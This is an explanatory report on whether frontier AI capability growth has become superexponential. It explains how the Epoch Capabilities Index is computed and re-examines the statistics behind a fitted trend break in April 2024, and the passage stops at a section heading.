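# Whether frontier AI capability growth has become superexponential: evidence from benchmark indices and what would confirm it

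## What it means for capability growth to be superexponential

Frontier AI capability growth is the rise over time in what the most advanced AI systems can do. Researchers track it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with known answers, and with indices that combine a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The present debate centres on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. The highest ECI score was about 126 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. By November 2026 it had reached 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

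Benchmark indices of frontier AI capability have risen faster since 2024 than they did before, but people disagree about the pattern of growth. The pace may have increased once, around 2024, and stayed constant since, or it may still be increasing each year, in which case the growth is superexponential. These two patterns look similar over a short period but imply very different levels of capability in later years.

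### Three kinds of growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount every year. It grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time stays constant. Exponential growth can be slow, although people often use the word to mean "very fast". A savings account at 2% interest grows exponentially and takes 35 years to double. Growth is superexponential when the yearly factor keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

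The table follows three quantities that all start at 1, and gives the month in which each one reaches a given size.

| Size reached | Linear: adds 1 every 6 months | Exponential: doubles every 6 months | Superexponential: first doubling takes 6 months, each later one 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 18 | 12 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 42 | 18 | 16.3 |
| 16 | 90 | 24 | 20.6 |
| 32 | 186 | 30 | 24.6 |
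| 64 | 378 | 36 | 28.1 |
| 1,024 | 6,138 | 60 | 39.1 |

The exponential quantity multiplies by 4 every year. The superexponential one multiplies by a little over 4 in its first year, by between 6 and 7 in its second, and by about 14 in its third. The gap between them is small at first. The superexponential quantity reaches size 4 about 18 days before the exponential one, but it reaches size 1,024 almost 21 months earlier.

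The doubling times in the last column (6 months, 5.4, 4.86 and so on) add up to less than 60 months however many of them one takes, so the curve would double infinitely many times within five years. No real quantity can do that. Anyone who proposes such a curve for AI can therefore only be describing a limited period, and should explain what ends it.

The familiar exponential in AI research is the growth of the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, it doubled eight times between the release of GPT-4 and the point at which METR could no longer measure it accurately. Eight doublings increase a time horizon of four minutes to 17 hours.

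### Why a straight line can mean exponential growth

On an ordinary chart, steady exponential growth already curves upward ever more steeply, and the eye cannot tell it from superexponential growth. A logarithmic scale removes the difficulty. Equal distances on it stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 512 to 1,024. If a quantity starts at *x*₀ and multiplies by *g* each year, then

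*x* = *x*₀ · *g*ᵗ, and so log *x* = log *x*₀ + *t* · log *g*

which is a straight line with slope log *g*. When *g* itself rises, the slope rises with it and the line bends upward.

Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It treats the scale as linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, though the index is not literally the logarithm of anything. The zero is arbitrary, so calling a model at 150 "15% better" than one at 130 makes no sense. For a similar reason, Epoch regards the slope of a trend as meaningless on its own. Slopes are informative only when compared with each other, which is enough to test for acceleration.

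The case for reading the scale as log-like is empirical. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the index and compare its capability scores with METR's time horizons. They fitted a conversion on about 60% of the models in METR's data and kept the rest to check it. The capability scores followed the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. (R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains, with a maximum of 1.) The capability scores also appear to rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

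Equal gains in ECI points correspond to equal multiplications of task length. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. As long as that conversion holds, which the index's construction does not guarantee, a straight line on the ECI means steady exponential growth in task length, and an upward bend means superexponential growth. Ho and colleagues estimated their scores without using dates or compute, so they at least did not assume the straight lines in advance.

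### The three hypotheses

Let *y* be the ECI score of the best model and *t* the time in years since the data begin. The plainest hypothesis is a single straight line:

*y* = *a* + *bt*

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the number of points gained per year. If this model is right, capability has grown exponentially at a constant rate, and any apparent speed-up is random variation.

On the second hypothesis the trend broke once, at a date *T*, and ran straight on either side:

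*y* = *a* + *b*₁*t* up to *T*, and *y* = *a* + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂(*t* − *T*) afterwards

The slope ratio, *b*₂ divided by *b*₁, gives the size of the change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits this form, with two lines that meet at *T*. It puts the break in April 2024, with a slope ratio of nearly two. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a looser version, with one line for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and another for all other models. These lines need not meet, so the level can jump as well as the slope.

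On the third hypothesis the slope never settles. Epoch AI tried several curves of this kind, including a very gentle one whose slope grows only with the logarithm of time. Three of them mark out the range:

- Quadratic, *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*², with *c* above zero. The slope rises by the same amount, 2*c*, every year.
- Exponential, *y* = *a* + *b*·e^(*ct*), with *b* and *c* above zero. The slope multiplies by the same factor every year.
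- Hyperbolic, *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*), with *b* above zero. The slope grows without limit as *t* approaches the date *t*₀, at which the formula gives infinity.

The middle curve's name can be confusing because *y* already behaves like a logarithm, so a score that grows exponentially implies doubly exponential growth in task length. Even the quadratic, the mildest of the three, is superexponential in the sense of the table above. People had reasons to expect a superexponential curve before any data showed one. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many think time horizons should eventually grow superexponentially, once AI systems have learned general planning and error-correction skills.

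A single break to a steeper line is an acceleration, but it is not lasting superexponential growth. Suppose a quantity doubles every twelve months until 2024 and every six months from then on. Its growth is exponential both before and after the break, and the doubling time changes only once. Two joined lines can resemble a curve, so even if the true path is two lines, a quadratic may fit all the points much better than a single line does. Likewise, if the true path is a curve, two joined lines may fit much better than one. Rejecting a single line therefore doesn't distinguish a one-time break from continuing acceleration. That requires checking whether the slope is still rising among models released after the break.

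However, breaks can repeat, and a series of them, each to a steeper line, would amount to superexponential growth in the long run even if every segment were straight. A real acceleration may also lack a clear starting date. Ho and colleagues built their detection method around one breakpoint, and in a summary of the paper they suggest that real accelerations might be more continuous and need other methods.

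### Record models

Analysts usually fit these lines and curves to record models, which are models that scored higher than every earlier model when they were released. Claude Fable 5 set a record in June 2026 with a score of 162.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released a month later, did not, because it scored 161.1. Epoch AI found only 17 record models among the 149 in its study of the 2024 break.

The running record excludes so much data because developers release many models that they never meant to be the best. GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, came out on the same day as GPT-5 and scored 141 to GPT-5's 150. If companies released more small models next year, the average score of new releases could fall even if the best models were no worse, but the running record would not be affected.

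A curve fitted only to record-setting models rests on a handful of points, and a model whose score happens to err on the high side is more likely to count as a record. Epoch AI also points out that more frequent releases can by themselves make progress look faster. In its table, GPT-4 kept the record for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus passed it by a third of a point in February 2024. Since early 2024, twenty different models have held the lead, by One Useful Thing's count. Epoch AI therefore repeated its fits on the main numbered releases of three large developers, on the best score available each day, and on a line drawn from each record to the next. Its broad conclusions held in all three cases.

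### Two years ahead

Extending the trends shows how much the choice of hypothesis matters. Epoch AI fits a straight line of 14 points a year to the record reasoning models, and the line reaches about 170 at the start of 2027. If the slope stays at 14, the score is 184 a year later and 198 after two years. If the slope instead starts at 14 and doubles every year, the score is 190 after one year and 231 after two.

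A 33-point gap is large when every five points double the time horizon. Over two years, the steady path multiplies the horizon by about 50 and the doubling path by roughly 4,500. A system that could manage a one-day task at the start would manage tasks of about ten working weeks on the steady path and some 18 working years on the doubling path. Nobody has tested the conversion from points to time horizon anywhere near that far, so the second figure is better read as an illustration of how fast such curves grow than as a forecast. Even straight-line projections are uncertain. Ho and colleagues extended theirs by three years, to October 2028, and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They warned that slower growth in compute or faster AI-assisted research could make even that projection wrong.

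The same two possibilities arise when AI systems speed up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a METR finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, with better systems speeding up the work that produces still better ones, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But she also says that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so unless compute grows faster too, the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. A doubled pace is therefore compatible with a straight-line trend from here on or with a much steeper one. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, concludes that small changes in the rate of acceleration can dramatically shift when events happen.

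The two paths are hard to distinguish early on. Three months into the example above, the steady line has gained 3.5 points and the doubling one 3.8. That 0.3-point gap is much smaller than Epoch's 90% interval for the score of Claude Fable 5 alone, which spans 6.5 points (159.3 to 165.8). A second one-off break could also look like a curve for quite some time. If growth suddenly switched to 28 points a year at the start of 2027, the score would reach 226 after two years, close to the 231 it would reach if the slope kept doubling. A year later, the two scores would be 254 and 311.

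## How the Epoch Capabilities Index is computed

Epoch AI computes the ECI from a table of benchmark results, with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Most of the cells are empty. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 results for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about one in five of the 6,802 possible.

The calculation estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together, from the same table, because nobody knows the difficulties in advance. If it simply averaged each model's row, a strong model that was tested only on hard benchmarks could end up with a lower score than a weak model that was tested only on easy ones. Chess ratings are similar in that puzzles have ratings as well as players, and a puzzle's rating depends on which players solve it.

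The index's statistical method comes from item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who took different exams. It is usually applied to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks because question-by-question results are unavailable for many of them. For example, MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, enters the table as one percentage. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would roughly double its weight.

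The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. This is a simplification, but models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. When Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between pairs of rankings was 0.73, where 1 means identical order. For benchmarks from different subject areas, it was still 0.68.

### One curve for every benchmark

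The model behind the index is a single formula:

score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

*C* is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI score. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as *C*. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score approaches 100% as *C* rises above *D* and 0% as *C* falls below it, tracing an S-shaped curve.

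The remaining number, *a*, is the steepness of the curve, and it depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them, and *a* is large. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions has a small *a*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a steepness of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and one with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

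### An example with three models and two tests

Suppose that three models have taken an easy test and a hard test, with two cells empty.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – |
| Middle | 88% | 12% |
| New | – | 27% |

Old and New have no test in common. To place them on one scale, it helps to solve the formula for *C*, writing *s* for the score:

*C* = *D* + (1/*a*) · ln(*s*/(1 − *s*))

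Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and this example does the same with Old and Middle. Old scored 50% on the easy test, so the test's difficulty is also 130. Middle scored 88%, and ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2. Dividing this by the 20 points between the models gives the easy test a steepness of about 0.1.

We assume for now that the hard test has the same steepness. Middle's 12% gives ln(0.12/0.88), or about −2, so the hard test's difficulty is 20 points above Middle, at 170. New's 27% gives about −1, which puts New 10 points below that difficulty, at 160, and 30 points ahead of Old. We can also use the formula to fill in the empty cells. New should score about 95% on the easy test, and Old about 2% on the hard one.

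New's position depends on the steepness assumed for the hard test. If the steepness were 0.2, the test's difficulty would be 160 and New would be at 155, and all four known scores would fit just as well. Giving Old the hard test would help only a little, because its expected score is 1.8% under one assumption and 0.2% under the other, and luck could hide that difference on a test of a few hundred questions. A fourth model that had taken both tests, with scores well away from 0% and 100%, would make it much easier to tell which steepness is right. The real index depends on many such overlaps.

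### Each point multiplies the odds

The odds of success are the number of right answers for each wrong one, *s*/(1 − *s*). A score of 50% means odds of 1, and 80% means odds of 4. From the formula,

*s*/(1 − *s*) = e^(*a*(*C* − *D*))

Adding one point to *C* multiplies the odds by e^*a*, whatever the model's starting level. Each point multiplies the odds by 1.08 on WeirdML and by 1.23 on ARC-AGI. Equal gains on the index can therefore correspond to very different percentage-point gains on a benchmark. On any one benchmark, going from 1% to 2%, from 50% to 67% or from 98% to 99% takes about the same number of index points, because each roughly doubles the odds.

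Now let capability rise along a straight line, *C* = *C*₀ + *bt*, with *t* in years. The odds become

e^(*a*(*C*₀ − *D*)) · e^(*abt*)

and multiply by the same factor, e^(*ab*), every year. At 14 points a year, the slope that Epoch AI fits to reasoning models, the odds multiply by about 3 each year on WeirdML and by about 19 on ARC-AGI. At 6 points a year, its slope for the other models, the factors are 1.6 and 3.5. The factor differs from one benchmark to the next, but a straight line in *C* means exponentially growing odds on all of them, and a line that bends upward means superexponential growth in the odds. On any single benchmark, the ECI is the logarithm of the odds apart from a shift and a stretch. The stretch varies between benchmarks, which is why the index as a whole is not literally a logarithm.

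This reading depends on the choice of curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, in place of the S-curve. With the straight line, each extra point adds a fixed number of percentage points instead of multiplying the odds by a constant. The two fitted the benchmark scores about equally well, with an R² of 0.87 for the straight line and 0.86 for the S-curve.

### Estimating everything at once

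The paper estimates 179 capabilities, plus a difficulty and a steepness for each of 38 benchmarks, for a total of 255 unknowns. The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1, predicts the 1,324 known scores, and adjusts the unknowns to minimize the sum of the squared errors on those scores. A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates stable. The calculation usually takes a few seconds.

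The zero of the scale and the size of a point are arbitrary, because the predicted scores depend only on *a*(*C* − *D*). Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving every steepness. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 2.28, and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Using other benchmarks as the reference changed the results very little.

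For the ECI, Epoch AI uses the two models as anchors and converts all other scores linearly:

ECI = 130 + 20 · (*C* − *C*(Sonnet)) / (*C*(GPT-5) − *C*(Sonnet))

With the paper's figures, o1 scores 130 + 20 · 0.47/0.84, or about 141. Epoch AI says it may revisit these anchors as new models and benchmarks arrive.

Early editions of the index used bootstrap resampling to measure uncertainty. Epoch AI drew scores from the table at random with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all. It then refitted the whole statistical model to the new set, and repeated this many times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the resulting estimates bounded a 90% interval. An AI model had a wide interval if its position depended on one or two unusual scores, because its position then changed a lot between repetitions.

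Epoch AI now fits the same formula with Bayesian statistics. This produces many sets of values for the unknowns, with more plausible values appearing more often. A model's published score is the mean across these sets, and its 90% interval again runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, assuming that scores vary most when the expected score is 50% and less as it approaches 0% or 100%. If scores typically differ from the expected score by 10 percentage points when it is 50%, they differ by about 4 when it is 95%.

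The separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity still use bootstrapping. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they cannot show whether one field is speeding up more than another.

### Saturated benchmarks and their replacements

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, and it then barely separates them. In an early edition of the index, GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, clearly separated Llama 2-7B, which scored 17%, from Llama 2-70B, which scored 70%. But GPT-4 scored 92% and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much smaller model for programming, scored 91%, although their ECI scores were almost six points apart.

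The formula shows how fast the information disappears. A small error in the score, Δ*s*, leads to an error in capability of about

Δ*C* = Δ*s* / (*a* · *s*(1 − *s*))

The product *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.25 at a score of 50% but only 0.0475 at 95%, so the same error in the score causes an error in *C* about five times as large at 95%. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses Epoch AI's public code to calculate the effect for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. A score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. According to the post, real scores scatter less near 0% and 100% than this calculation assumes. Under Epoch AI's current assumption about noise, the uncertainty at 95% falls to about 1.7, which is still more than twice the uncertainty at 50%.

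Scores near zero carry little information for the same reason. GPT-4 got 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition maths problems, which shows that the problems were too hard for it but not by how much. The test was more informative for later models such as o3-mini, which scored 77% at its high setting. GPT-5 scored 91%, close to saturation, but only 27% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. When one benchmark stops separating the best models, a harder one can still do so, and models with results on both make it possible to place both benchmarks on a common scale.

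The connection is weakest for the newest benchmarks. When every model scores near zero on a benchmark, the data put no firm upper limit on its difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. Mid-range scores from later, better models correct the estimate, which also changes the scores of models already in the index.

### Which results count

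Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks with scores for 264 models, up from 41 benchmarks in its *Overview* and 39 in an early edition. Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 itself, including FrontierMath, chess puzzles and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. Another 32 come from outside leaderboards. For the remaining 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, Epoch AI uses scores that developers reported. These older tests can no longer separate the best models, but there is little else to measure the weaker models of 2023 with.

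METR's time horizons are now among the index's 59 benchmarks, but they were not when Epoch AI launched it. The two measures were therefore based on separate data when they agreed at launch. In newer editions, they agree partly because the index includes METR's results.

Epoch AI adjusts some results before they enter the table. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 25%, so Epoch AI rescales the scores to make 25% count as zero. It also allows for known errors in a benchmark. The first version of FrontierMath's hardest tier had an error rate of 40%, so the highest possible score was 60%, and a raw score of 30% counts as 50%. Many models can run at several settings, such as more or less time to reason. Epoch AI takes the best result on each benchmark, so the index is meant to reflect the upper end of what a model can do.

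To qualify for the index, a model currently needs at least four benchmark scores that lie between 10% and 90% after the adjustments. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives stability and fairness as the reasons for requiring at least four scores. GPT-4's 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME would not count towards the four. Once a model qualifies, all its scores enter the fit, including those near 0% or 100%.

### Why old scores move

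Every update re-estimates all the unknowns together. A model's score can therefore change without the model being retested, because new results from other models can alter the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks it was tested on. The table compares an early edition of the index, which covered 147 models, with the September 2026 edition.

| Model | Early edition | September 2026 | Change | 90% interval, September 2026 |
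|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 99.9 | 93.9 | −6.0 | 81.4 to 102.4 |
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 113.6 | −3.3 | 106.0 to 117.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 | fixed | none |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 137.6 | +1.1 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| o1 | 140.8 | 142.7 | +1.8 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 150 | fixed | none |

Part of o1's rise probably comes from a change in how effort settings are scored. The early edition scored each setting separately, giving o1 140.8 at medium effort and 140.7 at high effort. The later edition gives o1 a single score based on its best result on each benchmark. The upper anchor changed in the same way, from GPT-5 at medium effort to GPT-5 at its best. But this change cannot explain everything, because GPT-4.5 also rose by a point even though the early edition listed it at only one setting.

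The anchors' scores are fixed at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, so any revision of their estimated capabilities changes other models' scores instead. Suppose new data put GPT-5 10% further ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the raw scale, while all other models keep their raw values. After rescaling, a model at 140 drops to 139.1, one at 162 drops to 159.1, and one at 90 rises to 93.6. These changes are largest for models far outside the range between the anchors, and they move all the early models in the same direction, so the errors in those models' scores are not independent.

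For the same reason, the anchors have no interval. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to the two anchors, and intervals tend to be wider for weak early models with few informative results. In the September 2026 edition, o1's interval spans 2.8 points, while the interval for StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small model from April 2023 with a score of 54, spans 39.

Epoch AI leaves out models from before 2023 because too few results exist for them. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 older results to their own fit, the average yearly gain of record-setting models fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units on the paper's scale. They estimated the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Slower early growth would make later growth look more like an acceleration, but Ho and colleagues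 consider their estimates for these early models especially unreliable.

Refitting can also change a trend. Between the two editions in the table, the gap between GPT-4 and o1 grew from 15.1 to 16.5 points, which makes the average slope 9% steeper although neither model had changed. Slopes are comparable only when all the scores come from the same edition. Even within one edition, the early part of the trend is uncertain because GPT-4, the first record model in it, has an interval spanning 9.3 points. That is about a year and a half of growth at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for non-reasoning models.

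## The trend break fitted at April 2024

The claim that the pace of capability growth nearly doubled in 2024 comes from a December 2025 analysis by Epoch AI. Epoch looked at 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted lines to the 17 that set a record.

The standard index starts in 2023, which leaves little data from before the break. Epoch AI therefore recalculated the index with some older models added. It accepted older models with as few as three benchmark scores instead of the usual four, although every model that set a record had at least four. The recalculated index goes back only to December 2021 because Epoch AI had just two models from 2019 and 2020. Adding the older models barely changed the ranking of the others. Claude 3 Haiku moved the most, from 97th to 102nd.

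The table lists the record models and their scores from that edition of the index. The last column gives each model's distance from the two lines that Epoch AI's method fits to those scores.

| Record model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Distance from the fitted lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 8 Dec 2021 | 104.0 | 82.3 to 109.5 | −5.9 |
| GLaM | 13 Dec 2021 | 109.0 | 89.1 to 116.2 | −1.1 |
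| Megatron-Turing NLG | 28 Jan 2022 | 110.0 | 93.9 to 127.2 | −1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 Mar 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 | +6.4 |
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 | +5.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.6 | 118.3 to 131.0 | −1.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.3 | 116.7 to 129.5 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.3 | 117.9 to 130.6 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 May 2024 | 132.3 | 125.2 to 134.0 | +1.0 |
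| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.4 | 130.8 to 138.0 | +0.4 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 Apr 2025 | 144.0 | 141.1 to 146.3 | −0.9 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 146.8 | 143.9 to 148.9 | +1.6 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 148.8 | 146.9 to 153.7 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | fixed | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 148.0 to 152.5 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 | −0.3 |

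### How the search found the date

A single formula covers both of the joined lines:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *d* · max(0, *t* − *T*)

The last term is zero before the break date *T*, and *d* is the change in slope at *T*. For any *T*, ordinary least squares finds the values of *a*, *b* and *d* that minimize the residual sum of squares (RSS), the sum of the squared differences between the actual and fitted scores.

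Epoch AI did this for 5,000 values of *T* and kept the one with the smallest RSS. It excluded the first and last tenth of the dates because one of the two lines would have had almost no data there.

The best-fitting break date was 8 April 2024, the day before OpenAI released an updated GPT-4 Turbo. The slope was 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85. The two lines explain 96.5% of the variation in the record scores. A single line through the same scores rises by 10.9 points a year and explains 94.1%, so the case for a break depends on a small improvement in fit.

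Epoch AI originally made the lines meet by adjusting the height of the right-hand line. At a reader's suggestion, it later corrected the method to fit both lines at once, as in the formula above. This moved the break from 9 April to 8 April and changed the slopes by only about 0.1 points a year.

To measure the uncertainty, Epoch AI used bootstrap resampling, picking out the record models and refitting the lines each time. It obtained these ranges:

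| Quantity | Best fit | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

"Nearly doubled" is the middle of a range from a 30% speed-up to a tripling. The date of the break is uncertain by 17 months.

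### Are two lines better than one?

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because setting *d* to zero gives back the single line. A fair comparison has to charge for the extra flexibility. Epoch AI used two standard measures, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = *n* · ln(RSS/*n*) + 2*k*

BIC = *n* · ln(RSS/*n*) + *k* · ln *n*

Here *n* is the number of observations and *k* the number of fitted parameters. The first term falls as the fit improves, the second rises with each parameter, and a lower total is better. A single line has two parameters, its height and its slope. The two-line model adds a second slope and the date of the break, for a total of four. With 17 observations, ln *n* is 2.83, so the penalty per parameter is larger in BIC than in AIC.

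Epoch AI published the AIC and BIC values, and its score table is enough to reproduce them:

| Fit | RSS | *n* · ln(RSS/*n*) | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 236.8 | 44.8 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two lines | 138.3 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Both measures prefer two lines. A difference in AIC converts into an evidence ratio, which compares how well the data support the two models after the penalty:

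exp((48.8 − 43.6)/2) = exp(5.2/2) = exp(2.6) ≈ 13.5

The same calculation with BIC approximates a Bayes factor, the number by which to multiply one's prior odds given the data. Epoch AI's figure is 5.7. According to *A Join Point Survival Model for Brain Tumor Patients*, AIC, unlike BIC, tends to overfit when used to choose the number of breaks, so 5.7 is the safer starting point.

The odds that the break is real also depend on how plausible a break was beforehand, so neither number gives those odds by itself. In the discussion of *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, an amateur analysis of time horizons, one commenter suggested starting from subjective odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a single line. A Bayes factor of 5.7 would turn those into odds of about 1.4 to 1 in favour of a break. Someone who started at even odds would end at 5.7 to 1.

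Epoch AI also resampled the 17 record models 2,000 times, with replacement. Two lines fitted better than one in 90% of the samples by AIC and in about 80% by BIC, and Epoch AI took this as a sign that the break is fairly robust. But each sample contains only about 11 different models on average, and the repeats are counted as new evidence. This tends to favour the two-line fit because it is more flexible. A more direct check would be to generate many datasets from a single line with realistic noise, run the same search on each, and count how often a break looks this good by chance.

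### Seventeen dependent points

Seventeen observations are not unusually few for this method, which epidemiologists call joinpoint regression and use to find changes in disease rates. *Trends and impact of government prevention policies on pulmonary tuberculosis notification*, which covers the Chinese city of Ningbo, follows a convention that allows up to three breaks in a series of 17 or more observations, and Epoch AI looked for only one.

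Still, AIC penalizes extra parameters too little when there are few observations per parameter. The usual correction adds 2*k*(*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1), which is 0.9 for the single line and 3.3 for the two lines. The gap in AIC shrinks from 5.2 to 2.7, and the evidence ratio from 13.5 to about 3.8. If the size of the noise also counts as a fitted parameter, as it normally does in this correction, the ratio falls to about 2.2.

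The April 2024 date came from a search, and an analyst who tries thousands of dates is more likely to find an apparent change in slope than one who tests a single date chosen in advance. Both criteria penalize the date as one ordinary parameter, which may be too small a penalty. If the date counted as two parameters, the gap in BIC would fall from 3.5 to 0.7 and the Bayes factor from 5.7 to 1.4.

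The method also assumes that the errors are uncorrelated and equally large throughout, as *Trend of hand, foot, and mouth disease from 2010 to 2021* notes for the same kind of search. Record scores fit the first assumption poorly. If a model's score is too high by luck, later models are left out of the series until one beats that score. The o1, o3 and GPT-5 models also come from one company and took many of the same tests, so a mistake in a test's estimated difficulty can shift several of their scores together.

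Dependent observations carry less information than independent ones. If the 17 models carried only as much information as ten independent observations, and the proportional improvement in fit stayed the same, the AIC evidence ratio would be about 2 instead of 13.5. Nobody has measured the effective number of independent observations, so this example only shows how sensitive the result is to that number.

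The errors also differ in size, but least squares gives every AI model the same weight. Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 account for about three quarters of the two-line fit's RSS. All three came out before the break, and their 90% intervals are 18 to 27 points wide, compared with 4 points for o1.

### What the early models contribute

Epoch AI advises caution with its estimates for pre-2023 models and repeated the warning when it announced the result. It also reports that its conclusions do not change substantially when it excludes those models.

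Four of the six record models before the break are from that period. All four came out within 97 days, during which the record rose by 14.6 points. It then rose by 7.2 points in the year to GPT-4, and by only 0.8 in the next 50 weeks, to Claude 3 Opus. The slope of 8.3 points a year is an average over a very steep start and a nearly flat finish.

Refitting the published scores with later starting points shows how much this matters. The break stays at 8 April 2024 in every row.

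| First model included | Record models | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 17 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 14 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 13 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |

Excluding the early models cuts the slope before the break by two thirds and barely changes the slope after it, so the ratio of the two slopes more than triples. The reported ratio of 1.85 therefore depends on the early models. Epoch AI is right that the break remains without them, and the evidence for it gets stronger, with the gap in AIC growing from about 5 to about 16.

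A ratio of 6.1 is no more trustworthy, because the line before the break is then fitted to just two models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. If GPT-4's true score were 121, well inside its interval, the rise to Claude 3 Opus would be 5.6 points instead of 0.8, and much of the apparent standstill in 2023 would disappear. Epoch AI later relied less on the old models, keeping only GPT-3.5 from the extension in its April 2026 report and dropping them all in September 2026.

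### A break before the first reasoning model

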